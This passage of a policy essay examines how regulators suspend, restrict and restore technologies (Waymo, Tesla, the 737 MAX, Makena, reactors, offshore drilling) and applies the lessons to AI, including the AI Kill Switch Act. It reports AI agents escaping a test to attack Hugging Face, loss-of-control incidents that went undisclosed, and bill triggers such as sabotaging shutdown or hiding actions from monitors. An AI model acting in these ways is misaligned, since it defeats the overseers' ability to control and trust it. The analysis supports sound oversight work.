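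Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to take all of Waymo's driverless cars off the road or negotiate again. Instead, it restricted them from freeways, and passengers could still travel on ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing, so Waymo can't avoid it by calling its freeway trips tests. Restricting the triage agent to patients under 65 would work similarly.

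Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is a clearer public condition for return than the federal government gave in June for Fable 5.

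The episode also gives some support to Han and Boyle's argument for a separate restorer. Waymo itself decided in the summer that its cars were fit for freeways, and the same kind of fault recurred by November. But this is only one case, and the DMV might have accepted the same repair.

However, the DMV isn't fully independent when deciding whether to lift a restriction either. A company under an immediate restriction can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a member of its staff. The DMV therefore imposes the restriction, hears the objection and decides whether to lift the restriction, with no deadline for that last decision.

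The rules also let local emergency officials electronically order a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The official makes the decision, and the company carries it out through an existing channel. An AI regulator could require a similar way to block an agent's access to a laboratory or a payment system, though it would have to define the boundary more carefully than it would for an area on a map.

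### What California's permit leaves out

A Californian deployment permit for driverless cars has no expiry date and stays valid when the software changes. A company needs fresh approval to operate in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours, to add a vehicle model, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A software update does not in itself require approval, so Waymo could change how its cars recognise roadworks without asking first.

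This lets a company repair a fault quickly, and the DMV can act immediately if the cars have autonomous functions that the company never disclosed. But an update can make a car drive worse on the roads it already uses. The FDA's change plans deal with this risk better because they specify tests that the new version must pass.

The rules cover how a system can return to use and what records a company must preserve, two matters that Perez found AI laws usually neglect. Each car must store at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. But Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian *after* the collision, so this minimum would not have required the company to keep the most important evidence. The DMV can ask for more data, provided the company has kept it.

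Robotaxi companies also answer to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026, its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a passenger safety plan for new areas and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that the DMV's new rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged. Requiring two approvals gives the public two chances to catch a fault, but the regulators can also make conflicting decisions. In August 2023, the Commission let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service days before the incidents that led the DMV to seek a smaller fleet.

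Driverless cars are easier to supervise than most AI systems. Police officers and other drivers can see a robotaxi in a closed lane, but when the triage agent gives a patient with chest pain a low ranking, the delay looks like an ordinary wait. Waymo also develops the driving software and runs the fleet, so the DMV can give its orders to one company, whereas several organisations share control of the triage agent.

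### Tesla's recall by software update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has no power to license cars like Tesla's. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. It began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to a software recall in December 2023.

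A software recall is fast and reaches nearly every car without a visit to a garage, but it leaves the manufacturer in charge of the repair. The recall changed two million cars, but it may not have done enough to make inattentive drivers watch the road. In April 2024, the agency opened another inquiry after cars with the new software had crashed. It noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

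For the triage agent, the equivalent would be an update that warned nurses about older patients and let a busy department switch the warning off. A regulator that orders a correction needs to specify the result, such as a maximum rate of missed heart attacks, and test for it afterwards. In the Tesla case, that test came after the update had gone out to the whole fleet, so nobody had to approve a return to use.

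### Boeing and the delegated inspection

In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the FAA on March 13.

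The FAA knew too little about MCAS when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Congress had long allowed the agency to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, and the FAA delegated much of the work on MCAS to Boeing. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not learn of it. Boeing had much of the real authority over the aircraft's approval, although the formal power remained with the FAA.

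During the 20 months it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA used its control over the aircraft's return to service to learn what it should have known earlier. It required software that compared two sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down, wiring changes, simulator training for pilots, and a test flight for each stored aircraft. The FAA also stopped Boeing's staff from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and began handing that work back only in September 2025.

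Aviation therefore offers good evidence that a power to suspend can hold up even when using it is very expensive, since the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. It offers much weaker evidence that a regulator will act before a disaster. The FAA had an estimate of the danger in December 2018 but did not ground the plane then, much like the medical director who sees the risk and leaves the agent on.

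An AI regulator that relied on developers' own safety cases would risk repeating the FAA's mistake, and might have more trouble correcting it than the FAA did. The FAA already employed engineers and test pilots who could examine the repair. The other countries' decisions also made it harder for the FAA to wait, but fewer governments have the expertise to judge a frontier model for themselves.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

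In February 2011, the FDA granted "accelerated approval" to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. This allows a medicine onto the market on provisional evidence if the company runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. That trial of about 1,700 women showed almost no benefit: 11.0% of those given Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo.

The results were public by October 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the medicine a year later, held a hearing in October 2022 and won. The agency's leaders ordered the withdrawal in April 2023, about three and a half years after the results appeared. By then the medicine had a new owner, Covis, and the country had a new president, but the FDA had kept its power to withdraw the drug. The delay also meant that women kept getting the injections for years after the best evidence suggested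 they did not work.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the power to approve new products gives a regulator leverage even over products already on sale. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will decide whether to approve the next one. That leverage should be stronger over a frontier developer that releases a model every few months. It was probably weaker over Covis, which largely sold medicines it had bought from other companies, and it would be weak over a software firm with only one product.

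An AI regulator would have to withdraw approvals faster than the FDA has. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later, so a withdrawal as slow as Makena's would have ended long after the model was retired. A provisional licence with a fixed term would help, because the company would have to produce the missing evidence to keep selling. For drugs, Congress chose a different remedy in December 2022, giving the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and letting it require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

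### Limits on changing a reactor's licence

Owners of nuclear reactors have more protection against new regulatory demands than drug companies do. The NRC's "backfit" rule applies when the agency wants changes to a reactor it has already licensed. The agency adopted a strict version in 1985, but a court struck it down two years later because it seemed to let cost limit even basic safety. Under the version reissued in 1988, the NRC had to show that a change would bring a substantial increase in protection and that this increase justified the cost. Cost did not count when the change was necessary for adequate protection, and the full test did not apply when a plant was breaking existing rules.

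The rule made a difference after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The NRC's staff recommended that 31 American reactors with similar containment designs install vents with filters to trap radioactive material. The measurable benefits were smaller than the estimated costs, so the staff relied partly on benefits they could not quantify. In 2013, the commissioners ordered stronger vents but postponed the decision on filters, and in 2015 they decided not to require them.

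There is a fair argument for such a rule. Few companies would build a reactor if the regulator could demand expensive changes every year, and a hospital needs similar assurance before it reorganises its emergency departments around an agent. But the rule makes it harder to act on dangers that are hard to measure, and AI has many of those. *AI Deployment Authorisation* takes almost the opposite approach, letting an authority end a permission because it has raised the pass mark. A reasonable compromise would protect the licensee from costly changes that bring small gains, but not from changes prompted by new evidence of serious harm.

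Nuclear law deals better with sales. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent before anyone transfers a reactor licence, including indirectly through a change in who controls the company that holds it. An AI statute could copy this provision almost unchanged.

### The drilling ban that a court blocked

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar then suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 other wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge blocked the order. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others.

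Three weeks later, Salazar issued a new suspension with a similar effect. It defined the affected rigs by their equipment rather than water depth, and came with a much fuller explanation. He lifted it on October 12, about seven weeks early, after introducing new safety rules. Although the government had lost its first order, it still had the power to suspend drilling because the statute allowed it to issue another order with better reasons.

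A regulator that suspended every frontier model after one developer's agents escaped would face the same objection. It would have a stronger case for halting several products built on one faulty model, since their failures would likely share a cause. In the hospital case, the health regulator would need to record which products use which model version before anything went wrong. Otherwise, it would spend the first weeks of a lawsuit gathering that information.

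### How powers decay

A power can remain in law after its holder becomes unable or unwilling to use it. One cause is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US agency that supervised offshore drilling before 2010 also collected royalties from it, so strict enforcement could reduce the revenue the agency brought in. In 2008, investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the government split the revenue and safety work between separate bodies.

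A company can capture its regulator without giving gifts. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by December 31 so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the reactor run until February 16. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

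Regulators also stop using powers that are too blunt or take too much work. From the time it allowed driverless cars until June 2026, the DMV acted against only two companies. One was Pony.ai, which lost a permit in 2021 after a rounding error shut down its software and a test car hit a road sign. Makena was only the second medicine with accelerated approval to reach a contested withdrawal hearing. The DMV's reluctance in August 2023, and its action against Waymo soon after the agency gained milder powers, suggest that a regulator with graded options will act sooner, although a short record of enforcement can also mean that companies behave well.

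A new government can cause a regulator's powers to fall into disuse without repealing them. In early 2025, federal job cuts reportedly removed several people from the small NHTSA office that dealt with automated driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was helping to lead the cuts. The agency's legal powers over Tesla stayed the same, but it had fewer people who understood the technology.

### Powers that outlive their reason

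Regulators can also do harm by taking too long to let work resume. After Salazar lifted the drilling suspension, the government did not approve a new well of the kind it had halted until February 28, 2011. Some of that delay was reasonable, because companies had to meet new rules on containing a spill, but the crews of idle rigs could not tell whether the government was being careful or was still banning drilling in practice. Waymo could face a similar problem, since the DMV has no deadline for its decision.

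US airline licensing long outlasted its original purpose. From 1938, the federal government decided which airlines could fly which routes, partly to protect a young industry from ruinous competition. Over the next forty years, it rejected dozens of applicants and admitted no new major long-distance airlines. Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978, long after the industry had matured.

Weakening oversight is probably a greater danger for AI than needless restrictions, because it is harder to notice. A company whose product stays banned for no good reason will keep complaining and can go to court. Nobody has a similar incentive to complain when a regulator stops looking for faults, and the public may learn of it only after an accident. But complaints don't always get needless restrictions removed. In the airline case, the established airlines benefited from the restrictions, and the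 people who would have flown more cheaply were hardly organised. AI licences that kept out new developers could last for the same reason.

The triage agent's licence has an expiry date to protect against a neglectful regulator, and a deadline for a reasoned decision on restoration to protect against an obstinate one.

### The cases against the four tests

| Power | New version | New owner | New government | Costly use |
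|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV over robotaxis | Partly: the permit continues, but updates need no approval | Untested | Untested | Passed |
| NHTSA over Tesla | Partly: the first software repair may have been inadequate | Untested | Weakened by staff cuts | Partly: the cars stayed on the road |
| FAA over the 737 MAX | Partly: the FAA could ground it but had missed a crucial change | Untested | Passed | Passed, but only after a second crash |
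| FDA over Makena | Untested | Passed | Passed | Passed, slowly |
| NRC over reactors | Partly: required changes must usually justify their cost | Passed | Passed | Failed at Davis-Besse |
| Interior Department over drilling | Untested | Untested | Untested | Passed at the second attempt |

These judgements are rough, and a single case can make a regulator look better or worse than it usually is. The FAA passes the change-of-government test because it used the same power again under another president in January 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight.

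None of these powers clearly works for new versions of a product, which is the problem deployed AI systems will raise most often. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong when a company presents a major change as a modest revision of a familiar product. Medicines avoid this problem because the molecule stays the same. An AI regulator would therefore have to go further than any of these precedents, by testing important updates itself or specifying the tests in advance.

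More of California's entries in the table are untested than its good record might suggest. A change of government will test the restriction on Waymo if it is still in force in January 2027, when Xavier Becerra succeeds Gavin Newsom as governor and can appoint a new head of the DMV.

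## How the holders can be kept accountable

A regulator that keeps its powers under a new governor can still use them badly. It can stop a system without good cause, fail to stop a dangerous one, let a halted system return too early, or let its powers lapse. Companies, hospitals and ministers can make the same errors with their decision rights. To be accountable in Bovens's sense, they would have to explain each error to someone who can impose consequences.

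People are much more likely to complain about some of these errors than others. A company that loses its main product for no good reason knows it at once and can afford lawyers. The damage can also spread beyond the company. Perez cites an estimate that the 2010 drilling suspension eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. If a regulator fails to stop the triage agent, the victims are older patients who waited too long and don't know why. If a system returns to service too early, people are likely to welcome it until the fault recurs.

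A lapse in legal authority may attract no attention. In July 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost its power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants because Congress did not renew the law in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. The plants kept running, so nothing prompted the public to ask who was responsible.

Most schemes deal best with wrongful stops, where the injured party can lobby and sue.

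| Scheme | Stopping without cause | Failing to stop | Restoring too early | Letting the power lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive of June 2026 | Very limited court review | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Stated grounds and a right to go to court | Complaints, which the authority must take into account | Nothing specific | The Commission can sue a member state that sets up no authority |
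| FRONTIER Act, July version | A hearing at which the government must prove its case | Verifiers must refer imminent danger, but the Secretary need not act | Return can follow from the hearing, without new evidence | Weak, since the Commerce Secretary alone appoints the official in charge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reconsideration, court review and a report to Congress | Companies must report incidents, but the Secretary need not act | Nothing | The Secretary must update the rules every year |
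| Perez's proposals | Stated reasons and prompt review | A reasoned decision when a deployer presents credible evidence | Set conditions and a named certifier | Nothing specific |

The directive scores worst partly because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review. To challenge it in court, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

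People who stop a system on the spot should be treated more leniently than agencies. British railways have let passengers stop trains for more than a century, and the law punishes only those who do it "without reasonable cause". Perez reports that one operator still counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A hospital could adopt the same standard. A physician who halted the triage agent on a reasonable suspicion that proved wrong would have to explain the decision but would face no penalty, because colleagues who saw a penalty would learn to leave the agent running.

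### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal for ordering a halt to a running model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, and it had not become law by early December. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In the hospital case, it would cover the model developer but not the software firm.

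The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to find that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
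3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary cannot issue an order on a credible warning alone. But three of the four kinds of incident involve no physical harm, so the Secretary could often act earlier than California's definitions of a reportable incident would suggest. The fourth is so broad that it might cover fairly ordinary mistakes by an agent. The main safeguard there is that the order must be proportionate.

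The bill excludes all four if they happen during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI could have used that exclusion after the Hugging Face break-in, since its agents were taking a test when they escaped. The government could have replied that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. A safer bill would explicitly end the exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test.

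A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn affected users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance itself, for example by audit or inspection. That fills a gap in the EU's AI Act, under which nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped. A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.

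The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary must decide within five days, but silence counts as a refusal. The company would therefore have an answer within a week, though it might never learn the reasons for a refusal. It can also file a challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline for ruling. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the June directive, so a developer in Anthropic's position might win its case long after the ruling could help it.

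The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for the model's return. The 48-hour window makes this worse, because few companies could repair a serious fault that quickly. A petition can dispute whether the original order was right, but a company that finishes its repair in the third week has no procedure for showing that the danger has passed. The Secretary could also lift the order after a phone call from the company's chief executive, without any test of the repair.

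The Secretary would have even less to explain after not issuing an order, because the report to Congress is due only when there is one. Companies must report incidents within 15 days, but the bill exempts the nonpublic information they submit from freedom-of-information laws. A Secretary could learn that a model had hidden its actions from its monitors and do nothing, with no public record of either. Courts would be unlikely to intervene, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A short amendment could require the Secretary to tell Congress about each reported incident that did not lead to an order and explain why it did not.

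### Orders that give reasons and expire

Perez would let an agency act against serious, imminent harm without waiting for an incident. In each order, the agency would have to state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, set the conditions for resuming it, and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was still necessary. Nobody has tried all of these requirements together on an AI system, but some have worked elsewhere. A court tested the government's stated reasons for the drilling suspension, and the FAA required specified repairs before the 737 MAX could return to service.

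If the June directive had followed this model, Anthropic would have known which of the officials' differing conditions it had to meet. If some of the reasons had been secret, the government could have given the full version to a court and published a summary that at least listed the conditions.

Letting a suspension order expire carries a risk that letting a licence expire does not, because the system can then start again instead of having to stop. If an agency missed a renewal because two lawyers had resigned, a dangerous model could return to use without anyone having decided that it was safe. A statute could prevent this by letting the full halt expire but keeping a narrower restriction until the certifier approves the repair. The triage agent, for example, could return to use only for patients under 65.

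A separate certifier would need to be held accountable for certifying too slowly as well as too quickly, because otherwise it could most easily avoid blame by never certifying anything.

### Who learns about incidents

People can question a failure to stop a system only if they know there was a reason to stop it. Reporting laws are meant to provide that information, but they give most of it to officials.

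| Law | Company's deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, as in California | An annual report |
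| EU AI Act and code of practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office for general-purpose models | No individual reports |

These deadlines are too long for reports to help stop an attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even under New York's standard deadline, OpenAI could have reported it after it ended. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which argues for stronger information-sharing rules, recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and OpenAI identified itself as the source only on July 21.

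Publishing how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may report more candidly if their reports stay confidential. But secrecy also protects officials who ignore reports. An agency could publish the date and general type of each incident, and what it did in response, without revealing the technique. Vietnam comes closest to this, with a national portal that receives incident reports and publishes sanctions, though not the reports themselves.

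The frontier laws would also miss most ordinary failures. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for adverse-event reporting like that used in health care and transport, because many risks depend on context and may appear only after deployment. For example, if the triage agent ranked one patient too low, the error would not count as a critical safety incident in California, but forty such reports from different hospitals would show a pattern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for lessons on building such a system in the United States.

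### Employees and outside evaluators

A company can also decide that an incident does not qualify for reporting, and then officials may hear of it only from an employee. California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, keep those who use it informed, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

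The quarterly reports could matter a good deal in a later lawsuit, because directors who had received one could hardly claim they hadn't been told. But the whistleblower protection might not cover an engineer who doesn't work on safety, or a safety employee who reported a less than catastrophic danger, such as a medical product missing heart attacks. Perez found no AI-specific whistleblower provision in New York's law. The EU extends its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, which covers smaller harms but protects employees only if they report a breach, not just a danger.

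Outside evaluators, including those who now work inside developers, can provide evidence without any employee having to risk their career. Under European law, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. However, the panel cannot demand access to the model itself, and the AI Office does not have to act on the alert.

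Perez would give outside evaluators access to the evidence, along with enforceable rights to contest the findings and to get an answer from the supervising authority. The right to an answer would do the most to expose the authority's failure to stop a system, because it would leave a dated record of what the authority knew and why it waited.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts can hold companies accountable even where there is no licensing law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. That case concerns testing, whereas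 Florida sued earlier that year over ChatGPT, a product already in use. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also names Sam Altman as a defendant, so the claim against him would continue if he left the company.

California's suit has already brought out information that the reporting laws did not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman,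 who said that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and will keep working with Bonta's office.

The OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company, is one of the defendants, so it may have to explain in court how it used its rights. Internal oversight bodies have rarely faced an outside forum as powerful as a court.

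The financial threat is hard to estimate. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers instead, they would total $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

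A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, but companies can comply with such orders in ways that defeat their purpose. Perez gives the example of Apple, which was ordered to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and a court held it in contempt. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be held in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that doesn't mention the company's specific conduct. If Apple wins, judges who supervise AI companies will have to anticipate evasions in much more technical detail.

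The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes its consumer protection inquiry in October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, while the company was pitching its shares to investors. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models before. But President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his administration has been in other disputes with Anthropic, so outsiders may find it hard to tell an honest inquiry from political pressure.

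By early December, apparently no court had ruled on California's claims, and the FTC had announced no charges. Even if California and the FTC both win, their cases will deal mainly with companies that failed to prevent or stop harm. They will do nothing about a regulator that failed to act, because American law generally protects the federal government from damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions.

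### When the people change

Accountability can depend on what earlier holders of decision rights left behind, because a lawsuit over a decision made in 2026 may not reach trial until 2029. By then, the engineers may have left, another company may own the product, and a different minister may be in office.

Of the accountability measures, preserving logs has the strongest evidence behind it. The first public account of the Hugging Face break-in described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Without the logs, the simpler and less alarming account might never have been corrected. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, and someone other than the company should hold a copy. Preserving the model's weights is still only a proposal. Of the American bills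 Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act includes it. Preserved weights would let investigators run the faulty version again years later, but a stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen.

Naming a successor for each right, as the licence for the triage agent does, is also an untested proposal. The closest tested practice is the nuclear regulator's consent to licence transfers, which covers a change of owner but not the departure of a safety manager. Most EU member states were late in naming even a contact point, which suggests what can go wrong without named holders.

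The evidence for scheduled reviews is more mixed. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train at Holland Park pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. Investigators explained why, but a similar incident occurred at Clapham Common ten years later, and they listed the failure to apply the earlier lessons as a possible cause. A review every two years might have revealed this failure. The loss of CISA's chemical security powers shows the danger of making a power depend on its review. A safer rule would require the legislature to review the power on a fixed date but leave it in force if the legislature did not act.

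Regulators could also publish a record of each time they used a power, or considered using it and declined. The US Transportation Secretary already has to reply in writing within 90 days to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, and give reasons for any refusal. The Secretary can still refuse, but the reasons stay on file for successors. None of the AI laws Perez surveyed requires anything similar when an authority decides to leave a system running.

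Other industries have long used drills. American nuclear plants, for example, must hold a full emergency exercise every two years. But practice is more reliable at making people able to act than at making them willing to. Pilots train to abandon unstable landings, yet they are still reluctant to do it.

A drill also has to cover what happens after the halt. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its locomotive shut down. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The hospital group could switch the triage agent off for one quiet morning each year, check whether nurses can still rank patients and whether any test orders go missing, and give the results to the regulator. A new medical director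 would then know before the first real emergency whether the hospitals can manage without the agent.
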